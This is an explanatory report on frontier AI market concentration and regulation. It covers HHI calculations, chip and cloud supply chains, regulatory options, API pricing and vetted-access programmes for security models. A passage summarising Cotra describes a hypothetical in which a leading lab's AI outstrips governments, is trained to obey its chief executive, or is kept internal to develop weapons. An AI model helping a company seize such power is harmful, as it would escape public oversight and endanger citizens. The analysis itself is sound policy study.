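# Regulating Frontier AI to Prevent Control by a Few Large Firms

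## What does it mean to regulate AI for science rather than private control?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not its developer has released it. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build these models and decide who may use them, at what price and for what purposes. Researchers, politicians and some of the companies' own executives have proposed rules to change this. Some proposals would spread control among more firms, while others would give it to public bodies or put scientific uses of AI ahead of commercial ones.

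The term "frontier" is relative, and a model that qualifies one year may be ordinary the next, so a rule needs a firmer test. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, proposed one in his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. A standards body would choose a set of benchmarks (standard tests of ability), set thresholds on them and keep both up to date. Any model that met the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin, and models below them, for example from startups or universities, would be exempt. Because this test sorts models by ability, it would not identify a company that rents chips to every developer, or one that owns the main route to customers, though such companies matter a good deal to the question of control.

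Developers build a frontier model by training a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. They first train it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents, then train it further on worked examples, human ratings and problems with checkable answers, until it can hold a conversation or carry out a task. Training takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. Running the finished model takes compute too, because every request requires a new calculation, so a company with a fixed stock of chips has to divide it between serving customers and training its next model. In *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), Hassabis told the news site Semafor that labs must now "balance serving with training". Memory chips were the scarce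 part at the time.

A developer can release a finished model in several ways, some of which leave it with much more control than others. In its own products, such as Google's Gemini app, the developer sets all the terms. It can also sell access through an API, an interface through which customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Other businesses then build on the model without having a copy of it, and the developer can raise the price, forbid a use or cut them off. Publishing the model's parameters, or "weights", gives up most of that control, because anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model, run it and alter it, and the developer cannot withdraw those copies. Some models stay inside the company for months, during which only its staff can use them.

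### Three meanings of "concentration"

People who complain of concentration in AI may mean that a few firms make most of the sales, that a few firms hold the strongest capabilities and keep them from everyone else, or that a few firms have too much influence over government. These conditions reinforce one another, but they also occur separately, and a remedy for one can leave the others unchanged.

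*AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) summarises an August 2025 Guardian interview in which Hassabis said that leading laboratories already had systems of similar ability when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. He said they had held them back because of flaws such as hallucinations (false statements made with confidence). Hassabis has an interest in giving this account, since his laboratory was one of them. If he is right, OpenAI gained its early market share without having the only model of its kind.

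An unreleased model has no customers and therefore no market share, yet the developer's staff can use it for research and to build its successor. In an April 2026 interview with Cleo Abram, Hassabis said the public was "perhaps" three to six months behind the laboratories, according to a transcript on the site Versolexis. Fear of exclusive control also predates the market. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 partly because he worried that Google would control extremely powerful AI (Fortune, 2026), and nobody was selling such AI at the time.

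Political influence doesn't closely follow either measure. Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic lead rival companies, none of which has a monopoly. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by July 2026 they had nonetheless arrived at roughly the same regulatory plan for the United States, with outside testing before release and a body able to limit access to systems it deems too dangerous. Their agreement may give them influence that sales figures don't measure. A company with a very strong model also doesn't always get its way with officials. That same summer, according to Axios, fears about cyberattacks pushed US officials into improvised regulation twice, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

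### Measuring market share

Of these conditions only market share has a standard measure, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). To calculate it, square each firm's percentage share of the market and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is near zero in a market of many small firms and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. Squaring each firm's market share gives large firms extra weight. A single firm with 40% of sales contributes 1,600 points, while eight firms with 5% each, and the same combined sales, contribute 200. The Justice Department's explainer, *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, gives the example of a market with shares of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, which comes to 2,600.

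If five AI developers have shares of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 percent, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 2,950. If the two largest merge, the new firm has 70 percent and the index rises to 4,900 + 400 + 25 + 25 = 5,350. The increase from any merger of two firms is twice the product of their shares, which here is 2 × 40 × 30 = 2,400. A merger of the two smallest would add only 50.

Under the Justice Department's merger guidelines, US officials class a market with an index above 1,800 as highly concentrated. If a merger leaves the index above that line and raises it by more than 100 points, they presume that the merger would substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. The imaginary AI market is thus highly concentrated before anyone merges, and only the large merger would trigger the presumption. The 2010 guidelines were more lenient, requiring an index above 2,500 and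 a rise of more than 200 points (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Officials lowered both figures in 2023, and the next administration kept the newer guidelines, according to the law firm Vedder.

A high HHI is not illegal by itself. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* summarises the main US statutes as forbidding such things as monopolisation and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a company can be very large without doing either. The HHI also depends on how officials define the market. Our five developers might all sell general-purpose assistants while only one sells a model that can reliably find flaws in software. The HHI would then be 2,950 for assistants but 10,000 for flaw-finding models. The calculation also excludes models that a company keeps for its own staff. The HHI is therefore a reasonable guide to sales but a poor guide to who holds the strongest capabilities.

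### The demand that science come first

Part of the pressure to put science ahead of commerce comes from inside the industry. In the Guardian interview, Hassabis said that, given the choice, he would have left AI in the laboratory for longer and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". AlphaFold is DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

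When Abram read those words back to him the following April, he described the plan in more detail. The best scientists would have worked together on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, in an effort like CERN, the European physics laboratory that many states jointly fund. They would have made sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might have taken a decade or two longer. Meanwhile, narrow tools like AlphaFold, each built for one purpose, would have brought people cures, materials and new sources of energy.

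At Davos in January 2026, in a session with Amodei that the World Economic Forum transcribed, Hassabis said the industry was doing too little work like AlphaFold and that "a slightly slower pace" might be good for society, though it would take coordination. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing. "I think so," he answered, then added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces the exchange from a newsletter by the journalist Robert Wright.

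Wright was unimpressed, pointing out that this is easy to say when nobody expects the other companies to agree. That is a fair objection, since a company doesn't have to act on a conditional promise until the condition is met. Still, Hassabis has expressed the same preference repeatedly, and Amodei told the Davos audience that he too wished for the slower timetable. Amodei said he wasn't slowing down because geopolitical rivals were building the same technology at a similar pace, and he could see no enforceable agreement with them. Both chief executives say they would like to go slower but cannot do it alone, which is a better argument for regulation than for trusting either company to restrain itself.

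The demand to regulate AI for science conflates the questions of who directs research, who may use the results, and whether commercial products should wait.

AlphaFold came out of a private company, so private control and scientific purpose are compatible. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation between two Google executives, Hassabis explains how DeepMind picks its problems. The team looks for a vast space of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, a clear objective to optimise, and a solution that would open up further research. A university scientist might well choose the same way. But a private lab's owner can change its priorities. DeepMind worked for years without pressure to contribute to Google's profits, and Albergotti describes it as now central to transforming the company's core products. Public direction would take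 that decision away from the owner, but a government might prefer weapons or surveillance to science.

Who may use the results is a separate question, which AlphaFold also illustrates. In a 2021 meeting, DeepMind's staff discussed setting up a server to which biologists would send requests, the usual arrangement. Hassabis calculated that the company could predict the structures of all 200 million known proteins within about a year, and proposed putting them all in a free database. By his count, more than three million scientists have since used AlphaFold. He singles out those who study malaria and Chagas disease, which mainly affect poorer countries and attract little commercial research.

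The release of AlphaFold's output is about as good as voluntary sharing gets, and it still depended on a decision by a few people in one company. AlphaFold was trained on about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out by experiment over three or four decades, which gives outside scientists some moral claim on the output, though they had no legal one. Isomorphic Labs, a company spun out of DeepMind, is developing more advanced versions for its own drug programmes, of which Hassabis counted 18 or 19. He also told Semafor that commercial pressure now keeps companies from sharing some research as openly as before. A duty to share would matter most for the results companies are least willing to share.

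The demand that products wait is the hardest to defend, and Hassabis himself makes much of the case against it. He told Abram that the commercial race had sped up progress, let ordinary people try near-cutting-edge systems and adjust to them gradually, and exposed those systems to millions of users who found faults that no in-house test would catch. He also admits that nobody, including OpenAI, foresaw how useful people would find chatbots. A rule that kept chatbots in the laboratory would have delayed that discovery.

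Waiting would also cost money. Amodei said at Davos that Anthropic's revenue had grown from nothing to about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. He also said that better models, which take more compute, earn more. Without product sales, the public or a very patient investor would have to pay for the chips.

It is also unclear how much faster the cures would have come. AlphaFold 2 dates from 2020, and in April 2026 Hassabis said that none of the drugs it had helped with had got beyond clinical trials. Even with better predictions, drugs still need years of chemistry and testing. A science-first rule would also be harder to apply to general-purpose models than to AlphaFold, which does one thing, because their scientific and commercial uses are hard to separate. For example, a version of Gemini, the model behind Google's consumer app, reached gold-medal standard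 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Banning the commercial model would also take it away from mathematicians, so the rule would have to govern who gets access and when.

Hassabis has not proposed anything so strong. At Stanford in June 2026 he warned of a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and asked for "smart regulation", the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reported. His July essay proposed a standards body resembling FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, with most of its funding probably coming from industry. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Later, models would have to pass the body's tests before they could be sold in the United States, and the body could coordinate a slowdown if the danger seemed serious enough. The plan would not reserve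 compute for scientists, require companies to share their results or hold back a product that had passed. It is a safety proposal, so putting science first by law would require other tools, either in its place or alongside it.

### The regulatory tools

| Tool | What it changes | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust enforcement | Which firms may merge, and how a dominant firm may treat its rivals | Merging firms and firms that monopolise or collude |
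| Structural separation | Whether one company may own businesses at two linked levels of the supply chain | Cloud companies that also develop models, for example |
| Non-discrimination duty | The terms on which comparable customers get access | Companies that sell models or compute |
| Public option | The supply of compute or models, by adding a publicly funded service | The government that funds it; private firms carry on as before |
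| Mandatory pre-release testing | When a model may go on sale | Developers of models above a set capability |
| Licensing | Whether a developer may train or release a model at all | Any developer the licensing law covers |
| Limits on private development | How far or how fast companies may advance the frontier | Private frontier developers within the law's reach |
| Public ownership | Who owns a developer and sets its priorities | The developer and its present owners |

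## Who controls the most capable AI systems, and why so few firms?

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest general-purpose models. These firms depend on suppliers, some of which have no competitors. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, used market data as of July 2026 to calculate the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of market concentration, for most layers of the supply chain.

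| Layer | Who leads | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced chips | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Advanced chip packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| AI accelerators (the finished chips) | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,396 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, 100% together | 4,174 |
| Chip-design software | Three firms, 74% together | 2,030 |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 63% together | 1,410 |
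| Use of frontier models | Top provider, 19% | 1,149 |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | Many developers | about 490 |

The cloud and model layers are below the US officials' threshold of 1,800, while all the chip layers are above it. Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that a source names, so each figure is a minimum. The study gives no index for accelerators, so the 7,396 here is 86 squared.

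### From chips to customers

ASML, a Dutch company, makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, and factories in Taiwan make 92% of the most advanced logic chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, does nearly all of the packaging, which joins the logic to fast memory. Nvidia sells most of the finished chips, known as accelerators. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites a bank's estimate from early 2024 that Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. That category is narrower than accelerators because it excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

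A supplier in this position has power over developers even if it never raises prices, because it can choose whom to supply in a shortage. Akimitsu makes a related point about gallium, a metal that accounts for a tiny part of a chip's cost. Doubling gallium's price would barely change the cost of a chip, but a chipmaker that could get no gallium would have nothing to sell. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium. It began requiring export licences in 2023 and banned sales to the United States in 2024.

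Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the hyperscalers, rent out most of the world's cloud computing. Akimitsu calls their 63% share a proxy because it measures revenue rather than installed compute. Cloud revenue also includes plenty of ordinary business, such as website hosting, and a provider that does this well can't necessarily host a frontier training run. The market for very large clusters of AI chips may therefore be more concentrated than a concentration index of 1,410 suggests.

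The products through which people use a model are at the other end of the chain, and the developer often doesn't own them. At the end of 2023, according to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI's own products had 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft's had another 30%. OpenAI's models powered both, so products built on them had 69% of the market. Google had 7%, but its search engine gives it a route to customers that OpenAI lacks. In October 2025 Britain's competition authority designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, including the AI answers that Google now shows there. Akimitsu has no index for the product layer.

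### Stakes and votes

The companies in this chain also own parts of one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) maps who supplies, funds or owns whom, starting from 36 model developers. The researchers' software searched the web for each month from November 2022 to October 2026, and a language model extracted these links from more than 13,000 documents. After filtering, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 links by hand: 45 were right in every detail, one had an error and four had sources they could no longer check.

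Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had the most investment links in the first half of 2026. All three were among the search's 36 starting points, so it was bound to find more about them, but the large deals are well documented. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI. Amazon committed $8 billion to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024, and Google also owns part of Anthropic, a direct competitor. The terms of such deals can be unclear even when they are widely reported. In February 2026, some outlets reported that Nvidia might invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a figure Nvidia's chief executive called "never a commitment", while others put the coming deal at roughly $20 billion.

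Some of this money returns to the investor. Amazon buys shares in Anthropic, and Anthropic buys chips and cloud services from Amazon. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that this arrangement removes a normal check on spending, because an ordinary investor wants a start-up to spend less on computing, while Amazon gains when Anthropic spends more. Amazon also uses its own internal models to estimate the value of its stake, and by February 2026 it valued its $8 billion investment at $60.6 billion. Grogan attributes high training costs mainly to this arrangement, which seems too strong, because demand from Anthropic's paying customers also gives it a reason to spend on training.

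Owning a stake doesn't always bring control, because at many technology companies the founders hold shares with extra votes and other owners can't outvote them. *Who Will Control AI?* (Renta, 2025), written for the advocacy group Americans for Financial Reform, reports that Mark Zuckerberg has over 60% of the votes at Meta and that Larry Ellison owns 40% of Oracle. It also gives Larry Page and Sergey Brin 90% of the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent. That figure looks like a mistake, since Alphabet's filings in recent years have shown a little over half. With that majority, the two founders can still choose the board that oversees Google DeepMind if they agree.

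OpenAI and Anthropic have less common structures. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2024 it committed to becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit would keep only a minority stake. Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. This form allows directors to weigh the public purpose against profit, but it doesn't determine who appoints them, which matters more for control.

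### Why the model market looks competitive

Akimitsu calculated the index of 490 from each developer's share of 164 frontier models released in 2025 and listed by the research group Epoch AI. About twenty developers of equal size would produce the same index, although three companies are in the lead. The index doesn't reflect their lead because it counts a developer's best model the same as a rival's much weaker one.

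If twenty developers release five models each, every developer has 5% of the releases, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 20 × 5² = 500. But if only three of them have a model that can finish a week's programming without help, a customer who needs that has only three sellers to choose from. If those three share the sales equally, the index for that market is about 3,333. Both figures are correct, but the second is much more relevant to who controls the most capable systems.

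The usage figure has a different weakness because it covers only OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers send requests to many companies' models through one account. On 20 July 2026, every provider had less than a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic. Chinese open-weight models handled about 66% and American developers' models about 33%. But people who sign up for a routing service are likely to shop around, and the data leave out all use of the ChatGPT and Gemini apps. Akimitsu calls the data a snapshot rather than a census, and they are weak evidence about the market as a whole. They are still decent evidence that a lot of paid work doesn't need the strongest model.

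Sorting the same releases by country gives a very different result, with the index rising from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in 2026. The 2026 figure covers only the 23 models released by July, so a few more launches could change it considerably. The 2025 figure of roughly 4,040 is firmer because it covers 164 models, of which Chinese organisations released 79 and American ones 68. If a court split an American developer in two, the index by firm would fall but the index by country would not change.

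The gap between the leaders is small. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, wrote in June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. Korinek and Vipra found something similar in November 2024 using a public leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers without being told which is which. The leaderboard turns a difference in scores, Δ, into a chance of winning:

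P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

OpenAI's best model led Google's by 37 points, so users would have preferred its answer to Google's about 55% of the time. They would have preferred it to Anthropic's, then in fourth place, about 58% of the time.

These percentages make models look more alike than they are. After some twenty months of rapid progress, OpenAI's best model was by then 154 points ahead of the original GPT-4, which under the formula gives it only a 71% chance of winning. An old model often does as well as a new one on everyday requests, but the differences are larger on hard tasks, which are the ones that matter for science and security.

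### Why so few firms stay at the frontier

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Suppose a model costs F to develop and v for each request it answers. One firm serving Q requests spends F + vQ, while two firms sharing the same requests spend 2F + vQ, duplicating the development cost. *Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market*, a report by Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk for the research organisation RAND, adapts the general criteria for natural monopoly to the way developers produce models and applies them to pre-trained models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini.

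The costs of developing an AI model fit the definition of a natural monopoly quite well. Korinek and Vipra divide them into a large fixed cost for initial training, a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each field, and a low cost per request. Because one model can edit a text, plan a holiday and check a program, the developer spreads the training cost over many industries. But the definition assumes that customers would be content with a single product. If they want different things from different models, or want rivals to keep prices down, they benefit from a second developer's spending on training.

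An example with invented numbers shows how the number of firms can fall while the market grows. Suppose developers together earn $100 billion a year after paying for the computing that serves their customers, and split it equally. If each has to spend $20 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier, the market can sustain 100 / 20 = 5 firms.

If the margin now rises to $150 billion and the fixed cost to $40 billion, the market can sustain three firms, since 150 / 40 = 3.75. Each takes in $50 billion and has $10 billion left after the fixed cost. A fourth firm would cut each firm's share to $37.5 billion, which wouldn't cover the fixed cost. The market has grown by half, but its HHI has risen from 2,000 to 3,333. Real competition would be messier, since another rival would also push prices down, and an owner as rich as Google can fund a loss-making developer for years.

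The number of firms that can survive depends on whether fixed costs or margins grow faster. Korinek and Vipra think the number "a market of a given size can support is shrinking fast", but that the growth of the market offsets this. Leading developers have increased the compute behind their models by a factor of 4.1 a year over 15 years, and spending on it has risen about threefold a year. Grogan collects estimates of about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019, $60 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and around $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Such estimates usually cover only the final training run and leave out the experiments before it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) grew roughly tenfold a year from 2023 to 2025. On these figures the market has been growing faster than the cost of entry, although revenue isn't margin, and tenfold growth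 is much easier from a small base. Rising fixed costs alone therefore don't prove that the number of firms must fall.

Developers also need skilled researchers and training data, which money can't quickly buy. Good researchers want enough compute to test their ideas, so a company that has chips finds it easier to hire them. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, adds that high-quality training text is running short, which favours companies with large stores of their users' data. Text is also harder for newcomers to get than it was for early developers. Developers could collect text from news sites freely for years, but by 2024, 79% of news sites in the United States had blocked OpenAI's web crawlers.

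Large companies can also take over a smaller company's staff without buying the company itself. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the employees of Inflection AI, a model developer, and paid Inflection $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai.

A firm that operates at more than one layer can also use its position in one to weaken rivals in another. A hyperscaler that develops its own models also sells computing to rival developers, so it could refuse them chips or serve them last. Economists call this foreclosure, and it can also happen further down the chain. Brookings' *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, an early version of Korinek and Vipra's argument, warned that developers could extend their power into the businesses that use their models. For instance, a developer that sells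 a model to legal-software companies could launch its own legal software and charge those companies more for the model.

The last force is specific to AI. A laboratory with a better model can use it to write code and plan experiments, which helps it build its next model sooner. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop" and say that in the extreme case it could create a large monopoly. They also note that network effects, which helped a few social media and search companies drive out rivals, are weaker for AI models. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful because your friends use it. If one developer gets far ahead, faster research is a more likely cause than loyal users.

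### How followers catch up

When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, no other model matched GPT-4. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had models that scored above the original GPT-4, and several were free to download. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and within 17 months it had one of the three highest-ranked models. A rich newcomer could catch up with the leading developers quickly in 2024, but doing so would cost a good deal more now.

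Followers learn from leading developers partly through ordinary imitation. Researchers publish methods and change employers, and news that something works saves others from trying things that don't. Distillation is a more direct method, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This spares the follower much of the expense of finding out what a good answer looks like. The leader can forbid distillation in its terms of service, but a distiller's questions can look much like any other customer's. A follower can copy only the behaviour it has access to, however, so it cannot distil a model that the leader keeps for its own staff.

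The toy example changes if imitation is cheap. Suppose staying at the frontier costs $40 billion a year but staying some months behind costs $5 billion. The market might then support three leaders and many followers, who would compete fiercely for work that doesn't require the best model. This is a fair description of the industry in 2026, and it explains how Chinese open-weight models can handle two-thirds of OpenRouter's traffic without being the strongest.

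Grogan goes much further and argues that spending on training no longer protects any firm from competitors. The main example is DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese laboratory released in January 2025. It matched OpenAI's o1 at reasoning for a reported training cost of under $6 million, when American developers were talking about spending billions. Grogan also points out that OpenAI used less compute to pre-train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 and still got a better model. Both examples are evidence against the idea that the largest training run always produces the best model. But the $6 million, like most such figures, leaves out the cost of the research behind the model, and OpenAI put more of the effort for GPT-5 into later stages of training, which also cost money. Grogan also claims that open models have reached the frontier, but as of December 2026 the best of them are some months behind.

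How much those months matter depends on what the model is used for. A company that uses one to summarise invoices will hardly notice. But if a new model can find flaws in widely used software, whoever has it first can patch or exploit them before anyone else knows they exist.

### Where the market could go

In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) describes four possible futures that depend on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

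| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who does well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Application developers and distributors |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application developers |
| Specialised Frontiers | Not in specialised fields | Little | Companies with their own data on an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The few developers with enough capital |

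According to Gahntz, only one of four scenarios, Big AI, would justify what investors now pay for shares in frontier developers, while compute and chip providers win in all four. Gahntz therefore prefers policies that would help in most of the scenarios, such as making it easier to change cloud provider.

Present evidence fits two of the boxes at once. Routine work resembles Brent Crude AI, with many similar models running on a few companies' hardware, while the hardest work is closer to Big AI. The line between them moves as followers catch up. The claim that chip and compute providers always win holds only if customers keep buying AI services in large quantities. If they don't, the owners of half-empty data centres will be among the first to suffer.

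Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a bust like the ones that hit the railroads could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, recounts that the crash of 1873 bankrupted more than 100 American railroads and began a five-year depression. AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* gives a reason the largest companies might benefit from another bust. Their other businesses can pay for years of losses on AI, while a company that sells only models has no other business to cover its losses.

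Wheeler's argument depends first on there being a bust. *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) reports that three in four of some 200 technology booms that needed a physical build-out ended in a bust. Unlike most of those booms, AI already has customers. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. That revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. The funding has also become riskier. West (2026) testified to the Senate banking committee in June that Big Tech had for years paid for this construction largely from its own revenues, and that the industry now relies increasingly on complex and opaque financial instruments.

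Control after a crash also depends on who still has cash. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the boom to the fibre-optic bust of the late 1990s and expects that utilities and infrastructure funds could buy assets cheaply. He and Wheeler could both be right. A pension fund might well buy a bankrupt data centre, but it would have little use for a frontier developer's researchers and unfinished models, whereas Microsoft or Google would. Merger control would therefore matter most for sales of developers. The hyperscalers would also need sound finances after the crash to buy a developer, which is less certain if they have borrowed heavily to build data centres.

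Cotra is concerned with the opposite case, in which AI succeeds so well that the leading company becomes too powerful for governments to restrain. Today a lead of a few months means a modestly better model. If AI comes to do most AI research, and does it much faster, the same lead could mean an enormous difference in ability. As a hypothetical example, if some measure of ability doubles every year, a company three months ahead of its nearest rival scores about 19% higher (2^0.25 ≈ 1.19). If the measure doubles every month, the same company scores eight times as high (2³ = 8).

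By then, Cotra argues, police forces and armies might need AI to defend themselves against other AI, and only the leading company's AI would be good enough. They would depend on that company, and if it had trained the model to obey its chief executive, the state would end up obeying the chief executive too. Alternatively, the company could keep its best system to itself and use it to develop weapons.

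Cotra acknowledges that this depends on how fast AI comes to improve itself. It also requires the government not to intervene and the leader to keep its lead, although distillation and departing employees have so far helped rivals catch up. A developer with a highly capable model would still need chips made in Taiwan, a great deal of electricity and, in most cases, someone else's data centres. A government can cut off all of these if it acts in time. One reader replied to Cotra that partial or full nationalisation was more likely and would bring its own dangers.

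Keeping several companies level would help prevent any one of them from dominating, but Cotra points out that a closer race leaves each less time to make its systems safe. Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would have to verify that companies followed both rules. The first rule would also let competitors train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, a practice called distillation, which alone would tend to narrow the leader's advantage.

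## How is access to the strongest models sold, rationed and withheld?

Most customers pay published prices to use a frontier model through a monthly subscription or an API, and can use it for most things. Developers reserve some abilities for customers they have vetted, and only their own staff can use a new model before its release.

### Prices and terms

Developers measure use in tokens, fragments of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. They charge one rate for input, what the model reads, and a higher rate for output, what it writes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists rates of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for the company's most capable generally available model. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same rates for GPT-6.2 Astra. Both companies charged $10 and $50 for the previous version.

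| Model | Who can buy it | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Any paying customer | $8 | $40 |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Vetted security and life-science users | from $8 | from $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Any paying customer | $8 | $40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Any paying customer | $2 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Rosalind | Approved life-science organisations | $10 | $50 |
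| GPT-6 Cyber | Approved security customers | $20 | $100 |

Suppose a research group wants Fable 5.2 to review 10,000 scientific papers. At 12,000 tokens a paper, the model reads 120 million tokens. If it writes 1,500 tokens of notes on each paper, it produces 15 million, and the bill is:

120 × $8 + 15 × $40 = $960 + $600 = $1,560

The model then writes the review in 400 steps and rereads 300,000 tokens of notes at each step, which adds 120 million input tokens. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for text it has recently stored for the model, so the rereading costs $24 instead of $960. Drafting uses a million tokens and adds $40. The whole job costs about $1,624, excluding a small charge for storing the text.

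Most university departments could afford that, but fewer could afford to use this model the way Anthropic advertises, with one copy directing hundreds of others or even more than a thousand. If 1,000 copies each write a million tokens, the output alone costs $40,000.

OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its fastest service on GPT-6.2 Astra, rising to six times in March 2027, and takes 40% off some background jobs if the customer can wait up to eight hours. A million input tokens can therefore cost $24 or $4.80, depending on the speed of service. Very fast service is more expensive to provide, but such prices also help a company that is short of chips spread demand over the day.

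Subscribers pay a fixed fee for a limited amount of use, because without a limit the heaviest users would cost the company more than they paid. OpenAI limits use over each five-hour period and each week. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the newsletter article *Behold Mythos!* noted that subscribers might need to buy extra credits to use it after 23 June. Large organisations negotiate their own terms. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Rate Card* publishes token rates for enterprise customers but leaves discounts to each agreement, so an outsider can't tell whether two similar companies pay the same.

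The standard contracts also restrict customers from using a model to build a competing one. Distillation often breaches these terms, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum argues that this is a safety risk because a distilled copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But the restriction also covers harmless competitors, and it mainly protects the developer's investment.

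### Models for approved customers

Both companies also run trusted-access programmes, in which approved customers get a stronger or less restricted model. Anthropic announced its first, *Project Glasswing* (2026), in April. The company had trained Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The model found thousands of serious flaws. One, which had existed for 27 years, let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, just by connecting to the machine.

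Anthropic gave the model to eleven partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use. It wanted defenders to repair flaws before attackers had models as good.

This safety reason is strong. Google builds rival models and still got access, so Anthropic wasn't simply shutting out its competitors, although Google also owns part of Anthropic. The choice of partners still had commercial consequences. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products, were on the first list, and other security companies had to ask for the same advantage. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, which more than 200 companies and governments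 had by then.

Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it couldn't yet offer such a model to everyone, because nobody had built safeguards that were both strong and precise enough. Days later it released Fable 5 with safeguards that were strong but not very precise. They passed some high-risk security and biology questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and an Anthropic manager told Axios that they would also catch some legitimate security work. The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, works the same way. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model, and only vetted customers get the Mythos version.

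Since October, security workers have applied for access through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three levels.

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Time to a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, longer at present |
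| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and transfers between banks | Organisations, for up to 25 users | No target |

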